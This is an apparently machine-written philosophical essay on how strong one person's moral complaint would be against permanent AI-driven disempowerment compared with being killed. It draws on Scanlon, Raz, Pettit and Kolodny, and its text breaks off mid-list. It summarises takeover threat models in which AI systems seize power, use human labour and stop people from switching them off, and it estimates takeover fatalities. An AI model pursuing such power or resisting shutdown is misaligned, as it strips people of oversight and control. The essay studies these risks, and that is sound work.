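# Individual complaints in AI catastrophes that leave people alive but permanently disempowered

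## What is a non-lethal AI catastrophe, and what is an individual complaint?

A non-lethal AI catastrophe is one in which people survive the spread of very capable AI but permanently lose their influence over the arrangements they live under. Writers on AI risk usually call this permanent disempowerment and list it with human extinction among the worst outcomes AI could cause. They mostly describe both outcomes as losses for the species, whether of survival, control or potential.

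Some moral philosophers judge an act by the objections that individuals could raise to it on their own behalf, and they refuse to add many small objections into one large one. The best-known theory of this kind is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Even if disempowerment would be a disaster for humanity, someone who reasons this way would still ask what it would do to one person, such as a nurse or a retired bus driver, and how her objection to it compares with her objection to being killed.

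It is hard to say whether a person loses more by dying or by living on in good health under rulers whom nobody can remove. She would lose all her remaining years by dying, but what she would lose under such rulers is harder to name.

### What counts as permanent disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. In extinction, no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild the capacities that a viable civilisation needs. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. People might still be numerous and prosperous in this third outcome.

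Meaningful influence is a fairly modest standard. Sienicki and Sienicki mean people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the rules under which AI operates. People can have this ability without supervising every machine or understanding every part of the systems that run a city. A country could hand its air traffic control, its tax assessments and most of its medical diagnosis to software and still have it, provided that voters or ministers could take the work back. People may also lose this ability while their parliament continues to sit and pass laws, if it no longer decides anything.

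Permanence is a separate claim and is harder to establish. Dependence on AI, a temporary handover and a limited interruption of control do not amount to permanent disempowerment, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date. If people overthrew a machine-backed dictatorship after fifty years, their disempowerment would have been terrible but not permanent. A woman who was forty when it began might still have spent the rest of her life under it.

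This definition concerns humanity as a whole, and the Sienickis don't specify who holds how much of the influence. A discussion of individual complaints needs a definition that applies to single persons. Under such a definition, surviving people lose effective influence over the arrangements they live under and have no realistic means of regaining it.

Influence of this sort is only one kind of power. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from a distinction between power-over, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, and power-to, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. From there he arrives at three ways in which people could lose out:

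- Domination, in which someone else holds illegitimate power over them. The word "illegitimate" matters, since a basketball coach has power over a team that has agreed to the training, and nobody would say that the coach disempowers the players.
- Incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a good daily life: to get food and shelter, form friendships, find meaningful things to do.
- Disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer have a say in the decisions that shape civilisation.

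Bales mostly discusses domination that AI systems actively exercise, because he thinks merely potential domination would follow rather easily once such systems ran the economy and the armed forces. The potential kind is the relevant one here. In the sense that the republican philosopher Philip Pettit made familiar, an agent dominates a person whenever it could interfere in her choices at will, even if it is kind and never does so.

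A person can suffer one of these losses without another. For example, she may keep her income, her home, her friends and control over how she spends her days, and so suffer no incapacitation, while neither she nor anyone she could vote for has any say in where her society is going.

A gain in power for AI does not automatically mean a loss for people. Bales points out that power-over must be held over somebody, but power-to need not be. A researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, since money, computing and energy help with almost any goal. It takes a further step to show that humans would end up powerless.

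### How it could come about

Bales explains how people could lose power by the most familiar route, in which AI systems seize it themselves. Suppose that many systems pursue goals, outperform people in most fields and already run much of the economy and the armed forces. Power over humans would help these systems achieve their goals, because they could use human labour and stop humans from switching them off or building rivals. How much people would lose depends a good deal on what those goals are. A system with a narrow task has little reason to steer civilisation, but one whose goals involve long periods and vast resources has strong reason to, and may come to treat even slight human interference as an obstacle.

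Bales acknowledges the argument's weak points. Systems that are too weak cannot control people, and systems that are strong enough may not benefit from human labour or be threatened by human anger, so the argument works best for a middle range of ability that might not exist. Trade may also take fewer resources than force, as it often does between countries. To remove the threat from humans, a system might need only to keep a few dangerous technologies out of their hands, much as governments do now. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative. His points also suggest that AI systems that did take control would not obviously need to make daily life miserable.

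*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route in which nobody seizes power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, largely because they cannot run without people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but less than this dependence does. If these systems no longer need people, they may stop serving them.

In this account, people lose influence over the economy first. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People earn by working, and firms make what workers will buy. Then a firm finds that AI does its office work faster and more cheaply, and that it can copy a good AI worker for the cost of more computing. Its competitors have to do the same. Young people see the jobs disappearing and stop training for them,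 which makes the next replacement easier. As wages shrink, what people want has less influence on what the economy produces.

The state has similarly depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. This gave citizens leverage and helps explain why governments built schools and extended the vote. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less need for an educated and cooperative public. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on something like oil revenue and can ignore its people. Machines in the police and the army do not refuse orders, and with good enough surveillance the state can stop a protest before it forms.

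Culture depends on people in a subtler way. Ideas have always needed human minds to survive, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people. This check weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch.

The parts then affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which speeds up the replacement. Fixing the problem in one part tends to move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the state just when it no longer needs them. Nobody has to intend the result, and every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

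This argument rests on a mechanism, illustrated with history, and gives no probability. The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency, since Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, remained one. Still, the argument does not depend on AI systems having hostile goals or a sudden jump in ability, so it is harder to dismiss on the grounds that Bales raises against a seizure.

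A small group of people could also use AI to rule everyone else. Bales mentions this possibility only briefly, but Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state shows how it could work. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security services. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can build their own power bases, and a ruler who antagonises too many of them risks a coup. Obedient AI removes that check. In this scenario, the rulers are secure because the technical problem of making AI do what its owners want has been solved.

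Rule by a few people would not count as disenfranchisement on Bales's definition, because humans would still be steering. That seems right for the species as a whole, but a person outside the ruling group would still have no influence and no way to get any. An account based on individual complaints should therefore count rule by a few as a route to permanent disempowerment for everyone except the rulers.

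### How seriously people take the prospect

The best-known survey figures do not separate death from disempowerment. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the organisers asked researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle nine-tenths of answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, but he suspects that they largely repeat what people have written, including the published polls.

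Since one number covers both outcomes, nobody can tell how much of it belongs to worlds with survivors. The question also covers only disempowerment that is "similarly" severe, so a researcher who thought a comfortable loss of control would be far less severe than extinction could properly have excluded it from their estimate. This wording presupposes a comparison of severity that a contractualist would want to argue about.

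In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses how many people would survive if misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die and the survivors to be powerless. His expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of everyone now living.

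Greenblatt's main reason is that AI systems would give up very little by keeping people alive. Doing so might delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources eventually within reach, so even a faint preference for human survival could be enough. However, killing large numbers of people might make a takeover easier. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and one reader replied that they could not go above a 10 to 15% chance that AI systems would care even a little. The estimate also leaves out gradual replacement and rule by a few people, where mass killing has less of a role, at least at first.

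Concern has grown during 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

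On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said they would give up on superintelligence altogether rather than develop it by a route that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit on AI's abilities should lie or who would enforce it. Their own text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, lists individual agency and freedom alongside humanity's control as things to preserve. A particular person can have and lose agency and freedom, but control over humanity's future is something people have together, if anyone has it, and it is much less clear what each person loses when it is lost.

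### What a complaint is

Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that, roughly, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To test a principle, one looks at the positions it would put different people in and the reasons people in those positions would have to object.

A principle might let companies deploy AI systems that nobody can later switch off. People who would have to live under those systems have a reason to reject it. But a stricter principle would also harm some people, perhaps patients who would die waiting for a drug that the systems could have found. We then compare the strongest objection to each principle. If the people who would live under the systems have the stronger objection, they can reasonably reject the permissive principle, and deployment is wrong.

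A complaint, or claim, is a reason that one person has, on their own behalf, to object to an act, policy or principle. The person can address the complaint to the developers, officials and voters whose choices let the outcome happen, rather than to a machine, which may not be able to owe anyone anything.

Complaints are personal, and this excludes more than it might seem to. The usual explanation of why permanent disempowerment belongs with extinction, which the Sienickis take over from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, is that it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential. That may be true and important, but it is not a complaint, because the potential does not belong to anyone in particular. A scientist who has given her life to a project that she hoped others would carry on for centuries may have a personal reason to mind, and then the reason weighs as much as it weighs in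 her life. (Whether people not yet born have complaints of their own is a further dispute.)

For Scanlon, the reasons that count are generic, meaning that people in a given position typically have them, whatever their individual temperaments. The complaint against disempowerment therefore still stands if one person in that position does not care who governs him, and it is no stronger if another craves power above all else.

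On Scanlon's view, the reasons also need not concern welfare. Someone can object that a principle singles her out unfairly or gives her no say, even if she is no worse off in health, money or happiness. So a healthy and contented person under AI rule might still have a complaint, whereas she would have almost none if only welfare counted.

### Why the size of one complaint decides so much

Suppose a doctor has one batch of medicine. She can use it to save a woman who will otherwise die, or share it among a crowd of people who each have a headache that will last the afternoon. Let *D* be how bad the death is for the woman, *h* how bad a headache is for one sufferer, and *N* the number of headaches.

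Someone who adds up welfare compares *D* with *N* × *h*. If a death is as bad as ten million headaches, then on this view the doctor should let the woman die when the crowd has ten million and one sufferers. A contractualist compares *D* with *h*. The death is worse, so the doctor should save the woman however large *N* is. Even in a crowd of a billion, no one has a complaint as strong as hers, because each of them would lose only an afternoon and she would lose her life.

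Philosophers who reject aggregation, the adding up of different people's claims, usually defend their view by pointing out that no one experiences the total. If a billion people each have a headache, each of them suffers only one.

An obvious worry is that numbers do seem to matter when a rescuer can save either five people or one. Scanlon answers that when the complaints on each side are equally strong, the additional people can object to a principle that would give the same verdict if they were not there, so numbers can break a tie. Others would go further and add up claims that are nearly as serious as the strongest competing claim, but not trivial ones. This position is called limited aggregation, and its defenders disagree about how serious a claim must be to count.

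The same comparison can be made with disempowerment in place of headaches. Let *K* be one person's complaint against being killed and *d* one person's complaint against permanent disempowerment, and suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* is a thousandth of *K*. With about eight billion people alive, an aggregator counts everyone's disempowerment as equivalent to eight million deaths. If a government could prevent it only by an act that would kill a thousand bystanders, she would consider the act clearly justified. A strict contractualist compares one bystander, who stands to lose her life, with any one of the eight billion, who stands to lose something a thousand times smaller, and sides with the bystander.

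If *d* is close to *K*, the complaints on the two sides are equal or nearly so, and the number of people affected can then count even for those who distrust adding up different people's complaints. Knowing that billions are affected doesn't settle the matter, because that gives only *N*, and the answer depends on how close *d* is to *K*.

The number of people affected, *N*, also doesn't help when directly comparing a non-lethal catastrophe with extinction. Roughly the same eight billion people now alive would suffer in both cases, so even someone who adds up losses across people ends up comparing what one person loses in each case. She can reach a different answer only by counting people who do not exist yet.

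Dividing humanity's loss of control by the number of people could understate each person's loss, *d*. An ordinary citizen's share of control over the course of civilisation is already tiny, perhaps one vote among a hundred million in one country among two hundred. If disempowerment took away only that share, *d* would be close to zero, and the catastrophe would consist of eight billion losses that hardly anyone could notice. But she may also lose things that do not come in shares, such as protection from an agent that could interfere with her at will, or equal standing with whoever makes the rules. Her loss also depends on the baseline, the situation with which the outcome is compared. Citizens of a working democracy have more to lose than people who have lived all their lives under a dictator.

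### Comfortable and harsh disempowerment

"Disempowerment" covers such different lives that it helps to fix two cases.

In comfortable disempowerment, people are healthy, safe and well supplied, and they live ordinary lives. But they have no realistic prospect of ever changing who or what governs them, or on what terms, whether by election, strike, lawsuit or revolt. Their minds are still their own; if AI systems rewired everyone's brain to approve of those systems, Greenblatt would class that as a form of death. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar scenario as relative disempowerment: crime falls, public services improve, purchasing power may even rise, and elections continue but decide little. In Bales's terms, comfortable disempowerment combines disenfranchisement with potential domination, but does not include incapacitation.

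In harsh disempowerment, people lose the same influence just as permanently, and also live in confinement, under constant surveillance or in poverty. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version they call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and food in a nominally rich economy, or live under a state that has come to see human decisions as a security risk. Redwood Research describes a bleaker scenario, in which AI systems that care only slightly about human survival wreck the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter.

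Both are compared with extinction, in which the same people die. All three outcomes are stipulated, not forecast. In reality a person faces only some chance of each, and on some views a mere chance weakens a complaint. But we need to know how bad the outcomes are before discounting them by their probability.

The comfortable case is the most artificial. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the comfort would last, since keeping humans well takes resources that an AI-run economy would have other uses for, and they think the process could end in extinction. A real person in that position would have reason to be afraid. In the test case, the comfort lasts by stipulation, because otherwise much of the person's complaint would come from the danger of death, and comparing it with death would partly mean comparing death with itself. The harsh case has a similar problem. People in a cell or without enough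 to eat have a serious complaint no matter who governs them, and would have it even if the confinement ended after a few years. The comfortable case is the only one in which the whole complaint has to come from the loss of power.

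## What freedom does a person lose under a powerful AI that treats people well?

Suppose a retired bus driver in comfortable disempowerment has a warm flat, good doctors and grandchildren who visit on Sundays. Her welfare is no lower than before, so she can't base a complaint on that. She might still say that she is no longer free, but nobody stops her from doing what she wants on an ordinary day, so it is not obvious what freedom she has lost.

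The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks freedom matters because people need it to shape their own lives, while Philip Pettit, also a philosopher, thinks a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over her. An AI that treated a person well could therefore leave her mostly free by Raz's standard but thoroughly unfree by Pettit's.

### Shaping one's own life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that Raz uses "autonomy" to mean both a life that someone has shaped through her own decisions and the capacity to live that way. Raz values the capacity only because he values its use. The capacity requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Penner says in *Taking Raz Seriously*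 that we can reasonably ask someone who has all three what she has made of her life.

A benevolent AI could improve everyday mental abilities such as reasoning competently, planning ahead and having some self-awareness, for instance by treating dementia or giving every child a patient tutor. It could also let them decline. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. He expects people to hand over one decision after another, including what job to do and whom to date, until they can no longer decide well for themselves. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. This is a correlation in self-reports, and putting less effort into a task is not the same as losing the ability to do it.

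Krook thinks people will let AI decide for them because deciding for oneself becomes illogical once a machine decides better. This assumes that there is usually a best decision. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, takes from Robert Nozick the idea that some good options cannot be ranked against each other. If nursing and music would each give a young woman a good life, and neither is better, even a perfectly informed AI has no correct answer to give her. It could tell her a great deal about both careers, but she would still have to choose. Wall assumes this view of value without arguing for it, but if it is right, people could go on shaping their lives however clever the AI was.

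Raz illustrates the need for adequate options with two examples. The Man in the Pit can make only trivial choices, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing but staying alive. Adequate options include large choices as well as small ones, and enough variety for people to use the abilities they have an innate drive to use, such as moving about and imagining things. A person's options are also inadequate if she must devote her choices to protecting the life she already has. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless she obeys, her options are inadequate, even though she could live well without the piano.

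The retired bus driver is neither in a pit nor on the run, and with more money, better health and more free time, she probably has more options than before. But she has lost some. Raz points out that certain options exist only because of social practices. A person can design buildings without being an architect, because being an architect also requires a recognised profession. Similarly, people under the AI could still stand for parliament, give speeches and vote on motions, but if the results changed nothing, they would not be legislators in the old sense. Most people would lose one option among many, but for somebody who has spent thirty years in politics, the loss would be more like the one the pianist faces.

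Wall argues that some enticing options make people worse at living on their own terms, and gives the example of the sirens, whose song no sailor could resist. An AI that supplied endless, excellent entertainment might give people more choices but leave them less able to follow their own plans.

An AI might also remove only opportunities to do wrong, such as fraud or cruelty to animals. Raz would see no loss that matters, because he thinks autonomy has value only in the pursuit of what is good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this claim is too strong, and Wall thinks that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range. On these views, someone who behaves decently because the AI has made wrongdoing impossible has lost something.

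That leaves independence. Two people may face the same choices, one because of a landslide and the other because someone arranged it. Raz thinks only the second case always involves an invasion of autonomy, though Wall thinks writers exaggerate this difference. For Raz, coercion is wrong partly because it can insult a person by treating her as unable to run her own life. But he thinks an ideal liberal state would not insult people when it used coercion to protect everyone's autonomy. If a benevolent AI only enforced ordinary laws against theft and assault, it is hard to see why it would insult people more than the police do. But if it kept people content by managing what they believed, it would be manipulating them, and they would lose their independence even if they gained in other ways.

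As Burra reads Raz, independence seems to mean the absence of coercion and manipulation. An AI that could coerce people but didn't wouldn't take it away. So the bus driver might meet all three of Raz's conditions reasonably well.

A case from Wall suggests that something is still missing. He imagines a person who has no significant options but is lucky enough to get the life she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it. Wall thinks her life is deficient because she does not control it. In comfortable disempowerment, this describes public life better than private life. The AI might set taxes and run hospitals just as the bus driver would wish, but she could not make it do anything else. She never had much control over taxes, though, even as one voter among millions.

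### Living at someone else's discretion

For Pettit, it doesn't matter that the AI leaves her alone. In *Republicanism* (1997) he gave three conditions for one agent to dominate another, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, spells out what they involve:

- The agent has the capacity to interfere. Interfering means removing one of the person's options, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do any of these.
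- It can do so on an arbitrary basis. "Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not unfair. The agent can interfere or hold back as it likes. An earlier wording, which Hamilton quotes in *Digital Domination* (2025), has "with impunity and at will".
- The power extends to certain choices that the person is in a position to make. Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs.

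Pettit illustrates unused power with an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. He says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

Some philosophers doubt that software can dominate anyone. Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will, so government by algorithm could even reduce domination by taking discretion away from officials. That may be true of a program that scores loan applications, although the bank's managers might still dominate applicants through it. The argument is less convincing for AI systems that run a society. Pettit counts something as an agent if it can reliably pursue goals in varying circumstances, guided by its own representation of those circumstances. He has people, councils and teams of lifeguards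 in mind, but a governing AI would easily meet this test.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. Sparrow starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. He argues that making superintelligence friendly, as many people who worry about it hope to do, would not make us free, because a kind owner's pets are still pets.

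Sparrow thinks a friendly AI would be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only in our interests. His opponents could reply that such power would not be arbitrary, but he follows Pettit in thinking that power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we can effectively contest it. His opponents could also suggest that the AI might ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, like a civil service. Sparrow thinks this is still not enough, because citizens need a government that listens to them and also need to be able to stop it when it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, because on the usual assumptions it could outwit any attempt.

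*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point about independent institutions. Voters do not run a central bank, but legislators understand its work well enough to monitor it and occasionally change its mandate. People can usually reform an institution that dominates them, but reform does not help if the domination comes from the difference in ability itself. A legal right for parliament to override the AI would be worth little if parliament could not use it in practice.

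Overthrow is a demanding test, since no single citizen can overthrow a government and citizens of heavily armed states may find it hard even together. Under Pettit's own, more detailed requirements, a state does not dominate its citizens if they can leave, if it has to treat like cases alike, and if they share equally enough in choosing and contesting those who govern. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison near her house should then have reason to think it was tough luck, and not necessarily a sign that the authorities were hostile. A benevolent AI could let people leave, treat like cases alike and hold public hearings, but it would still dominate them by Pettit's standard, because it would do these things by choice and people could not make it continue.

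Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats please us, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. This is plausible if people doubt the AI's kindness. But in comfortable disempowerment, they might have lived with it safely for decades and rarely think about it. Pettit's test depends on whether people have good reason for fear or deference, not on whether they feel any. If the AI is reliable, it is unclear that they have good reason to fear it, so the test adds little here beyond the fact that the AI has power over them.

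The comparison with pets is also a little unfair, because the bus driver decides for herself when to eat, whether to have children and when to go outside. An owner makes these decisions for a dog, and most people would hate to live like that whoever was in charge. Sparrow himself allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, though he regards the prospect as a threat.

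### Would we want there to be no God?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much. He sets it out roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist, since it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
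4. So they should not want such an AI to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the AI. God here can be any being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI, even one that belongs to no particular religion or never intervenes in the world. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to God too. God's goodness gives people no control over God's power, nobody could remove God, and nobody can meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, so someone who would like God to exist has to reject one of its premises.

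Luck rejects the first one. He imagines a future in which humanity has become so decadent and fearful that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it. In one version, a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests lets this happen, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, and concludes that people should want to be free only up to a point and should accept domination for the right reasons. He adds that parents cannot give children proper care and intimacy without having some power over them that they could misuse.

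In his last section, Luck says that a friendly AI might still turn out to be very bad, but if it were the right kind of agent, this would not be because it left us less free. The right kind would give people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere when it was right to do so. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be like this.

Luck grants that even a good AI would dominate people and make them less free, but he denies that this has to be bad. His example doesn't fully support that denial. He admits that the second future is not better for humanity's own interests at the time. It is better because the aliens survive, and their complaint against being destroyed is far stronger than any complaint people have about being stopped. People can still have a complaint even when it is outweighed, as it is here. The example also differs from the case of the bus driver, who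 isn't planning an atrocity.

The comparison with parents is weaker still, because parents' power is supposed to end. A mother who kept the same authority over a capable forty-year-old daughter would be wronging her, and under permanent disempowerment the AI's power would never end. AI also differs from God in that people choose to build it and others can complain to them about it, whereas nobody chose to put God in charge.

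### An AI that cannot want to harm us

In the cases so far, the AI could turn on people, however unlikely that was. An AI that cannot want to harm them is a harder case for Sparrow. He first considers an AI that wants to serve humanity and will never want to change. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would keep their freedom only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to.

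Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this, and he wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that most people are incapable of genuinely wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

Pettit draws a distinction in his 2026 paper that helps with this case, although he does not discuss AI. Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real complaint is about inferiority, had accused republicans of objecting to mere possibilities. Pettit replies that it can be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or merely possible *that* an agent with such power will come to exist. Suppose a landlord can evict one tenant at will, while another tenant has a secure lease of a kind that parliament might one day abolish. The second tenant should worry about losing that security only as much as it is likely. The first tenant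 has a further reason to object, even if the landlord will almost certainly never evict her, because the landlord already has the power to do so.

An AI is like the landlord if it could interfere but is very unlikely to. But if an AI's design rules out any wish to harm people, it could turn on them only if someone or something altered that design. People should fear sabotage or a fault in proportion to how likely it is, much as the second tenant fears a change in the law. Pettit's distinction therefore seems to count against Sparrow's claim that people are unfree merely because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Pettit might reply that goodwill is never a check, since Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* would still be under her husband Torvald's power even if he had nothing but goodwill towards her. But Torvald could change his mind, which this AI's design prevents it from doing.

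Even an AI that cannot want to harm people may do things they object to. If it serves their interests as it understands them, it may forbid dangerous sports, refuse to drive people to a party on an icy night, and override anyone who complains. Luck notes that Pettit calls it an exemplar of domination when someone imposes their own interpretation of your interests and discounts yours. If the AI could do only what people had deliberated on and told it to do, they would control it and so would not be disempowered.

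In an intermediate case, an AI might be unable to interfere with anyone's basic liberties and yet permanently control public spending, energy and everything else that people used to decide together. It would not dominate the bus driver in the choices that Pettit cares about most, but she would still be disempowered. Her complaint would then have to be about common affairs rather than her own freedom.

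The distinction also matters if people lose power gradually. Many separate AI systems might run different parts of society, and none might be able to control a person's life alone. Pettit would not say they dominate her as a group merely because they might one day combine. He gives the example of a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a newcomer as a group if each knows the others would back him up. AI systems that could count on one another in this way would dominate her as a group. If they could not count on one another, she would have to direct her complaint at particular systems, or at the firms and officials behind them.

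### Whether anything could make up for lost autonomy

Krook makes a much stronger claim than Sparrow, that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. He lists this among his paper's assumptions and supports it mainly with two comparisons.

Krook begins with the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were happy and well provided for, as if that made up for their captivity. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, as writing that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. But if the slaves were not happy, they never received the supposed compensation, so the example can't show that it would have been too small. Slavery was also wrong for many reasons at once, including violence and stolen labour. Pettit makes a related point, quoting the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that its wrongness is "heavily overdetermined".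 So we can't tell from this example how much of our horror at slavery comes from the loss of autonomy alone.

Krook's other comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to make a person's decisions for her. The singer Britney Spears was under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work, her daily schedule and whether she could marry, while she kept performing around the world. She told the judge that she just wanted her life back. This comparison is better because her guardian was supposed to act in her interests. It also shows that someone can be rich and successful and still have a serious grievance. But her father constantly interfered in her private life, so she lost both what Raz cares about and what Pettit cares about. Comfortable disempowerment need not take away both.

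Taken literally, Krook's claim implies that not even survival could make up for lost autonomy, so a person would have reason to prefer death. Neither comparison comes close to supporting this. People also give up some autonomy for other things, as when they join an army. Krook could reply that they give up only part of it, and only for a time. But then his claim would apply only to a nearly complete and permanent loss, which the bus driver has not suffered. Elsewhere he says only that the loss of freedom appears to cancel out the benefits, which is more plausible.

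### How strong one person's complaint is

On Raz's account, the strength of a person's complaint depends on how much of her life she can no longer shape. The bus driver still decides where she lives, whom she loves and how she spends her days. She has lost the option of taking a real part in public life, which is worth something even to people who seldom use it. This gives her a moderate complaint, which the extra options she has gained may weaken. A career politician's complaint is stronger. If the AI manipulated people, or if people gradually lost the ability to run their own lives, everyone's complaint could become very serious.

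Even then, the complaint would probably be weaker than a complaint against being killed. Wall treats autonomy as one part of well-being, alongside things like knowledge and achievement, and death takes away all of them. Some people value autonomy apart from well-being. They point out, for example, that a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment. This shows that other people may not overrule her choice even when she will die as a result, but not that losing the power to choose would be as bad for her as dying.

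On Pettit's view, the bus driver would have a firmer complaint, because it does not weaken when the AI treats her well. Luck notes that for Pettit non-domination comes in degrees, of both intensity and extent. An AI that nobody could check, with power over every basic liberty for the rest of her life, would be near the extreme of domination. Everyone else would have the same complaint, including people who never thought about politics.

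But an extreme degree of domination may still be much less bad than death. The AI dominates her partly because it could kill her whenever it chose, and it would be strange if that unused power were as bad for her as being killed. In his reply to Kolodny, Pettit explains why she can object to the power even if the AI will never use it, but not how much weight that objection should have. In comfortable disempowerment, this is her only objection to the AI's power over her private life.

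## Can people complain of ranking below AI?

Some people who dislike the idea of a benevolent AI in charge object more to ranking below it than to what it might do to them. Minsky's remark about pets is uncomfortable partly because a pet ranks below its owner however well they get on. If low rank is bad in itself, the retired bus driver may have a complaint even if she has lost no option she wanted and the AI will never turn on her.

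### Equality as a way of relating

Egalitarian philosophers long argued mainly about how much each person should have. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that they had lost sight of the aim, which was to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Samuel Scheffler defended a similar view a few years later. Philosophers call this relational equality. Two families with the same income are not equals in this sense if one has to step off the pavement to let the other pass. Income still matters, though largely because big gaps in wealth let some people order others around.

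Relating as equals has proved hard to define. Wilson (2024), reviewing Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023), thinks the book gives the most systematic answer yet. Kolodny starts from two familiar kinds of claim, which he thinks leave something out. People can ask others to improve their situation when this is not too burdensome, for instance by providing clean water, and they have rights against others invading their bodies or property.

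In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny imagines a boss who has no business reason to offer overtime or to withhold it. If she offers none, her two equally deserving workers have little to object to. If she gives one of them two hours and the other none, the other has a new complaint, although he is no worse off than if she had offered none. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) describes a law that announces harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, but deters both crimes equally well. Black citizens are as safe as white ones, but they still have something to object to.

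Kolodny explains both cases by a claim against inferiority, which is each person's claim against being set beneath another in a social hierarchy. He argues for it cumulatively in *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2024), a short summary of the book, by listing convictions about corruption, discrimination and democracy that he thinks nobody can fully explain without it. If he is right, people in comfortable disempowerment could have a complaint even though they are well supplied and unharmed.

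One person can rank below another for several reasons:

- The other person has more power or authority over her than she has over him. Authority here just means that people generally obey his commands, whether or not they ought to. Slavery is the extreme case.
- He has more power than she does over third parties. Members of a high caste may never deal with a particular low-caste woman, but they have more say than she does over everyone else.
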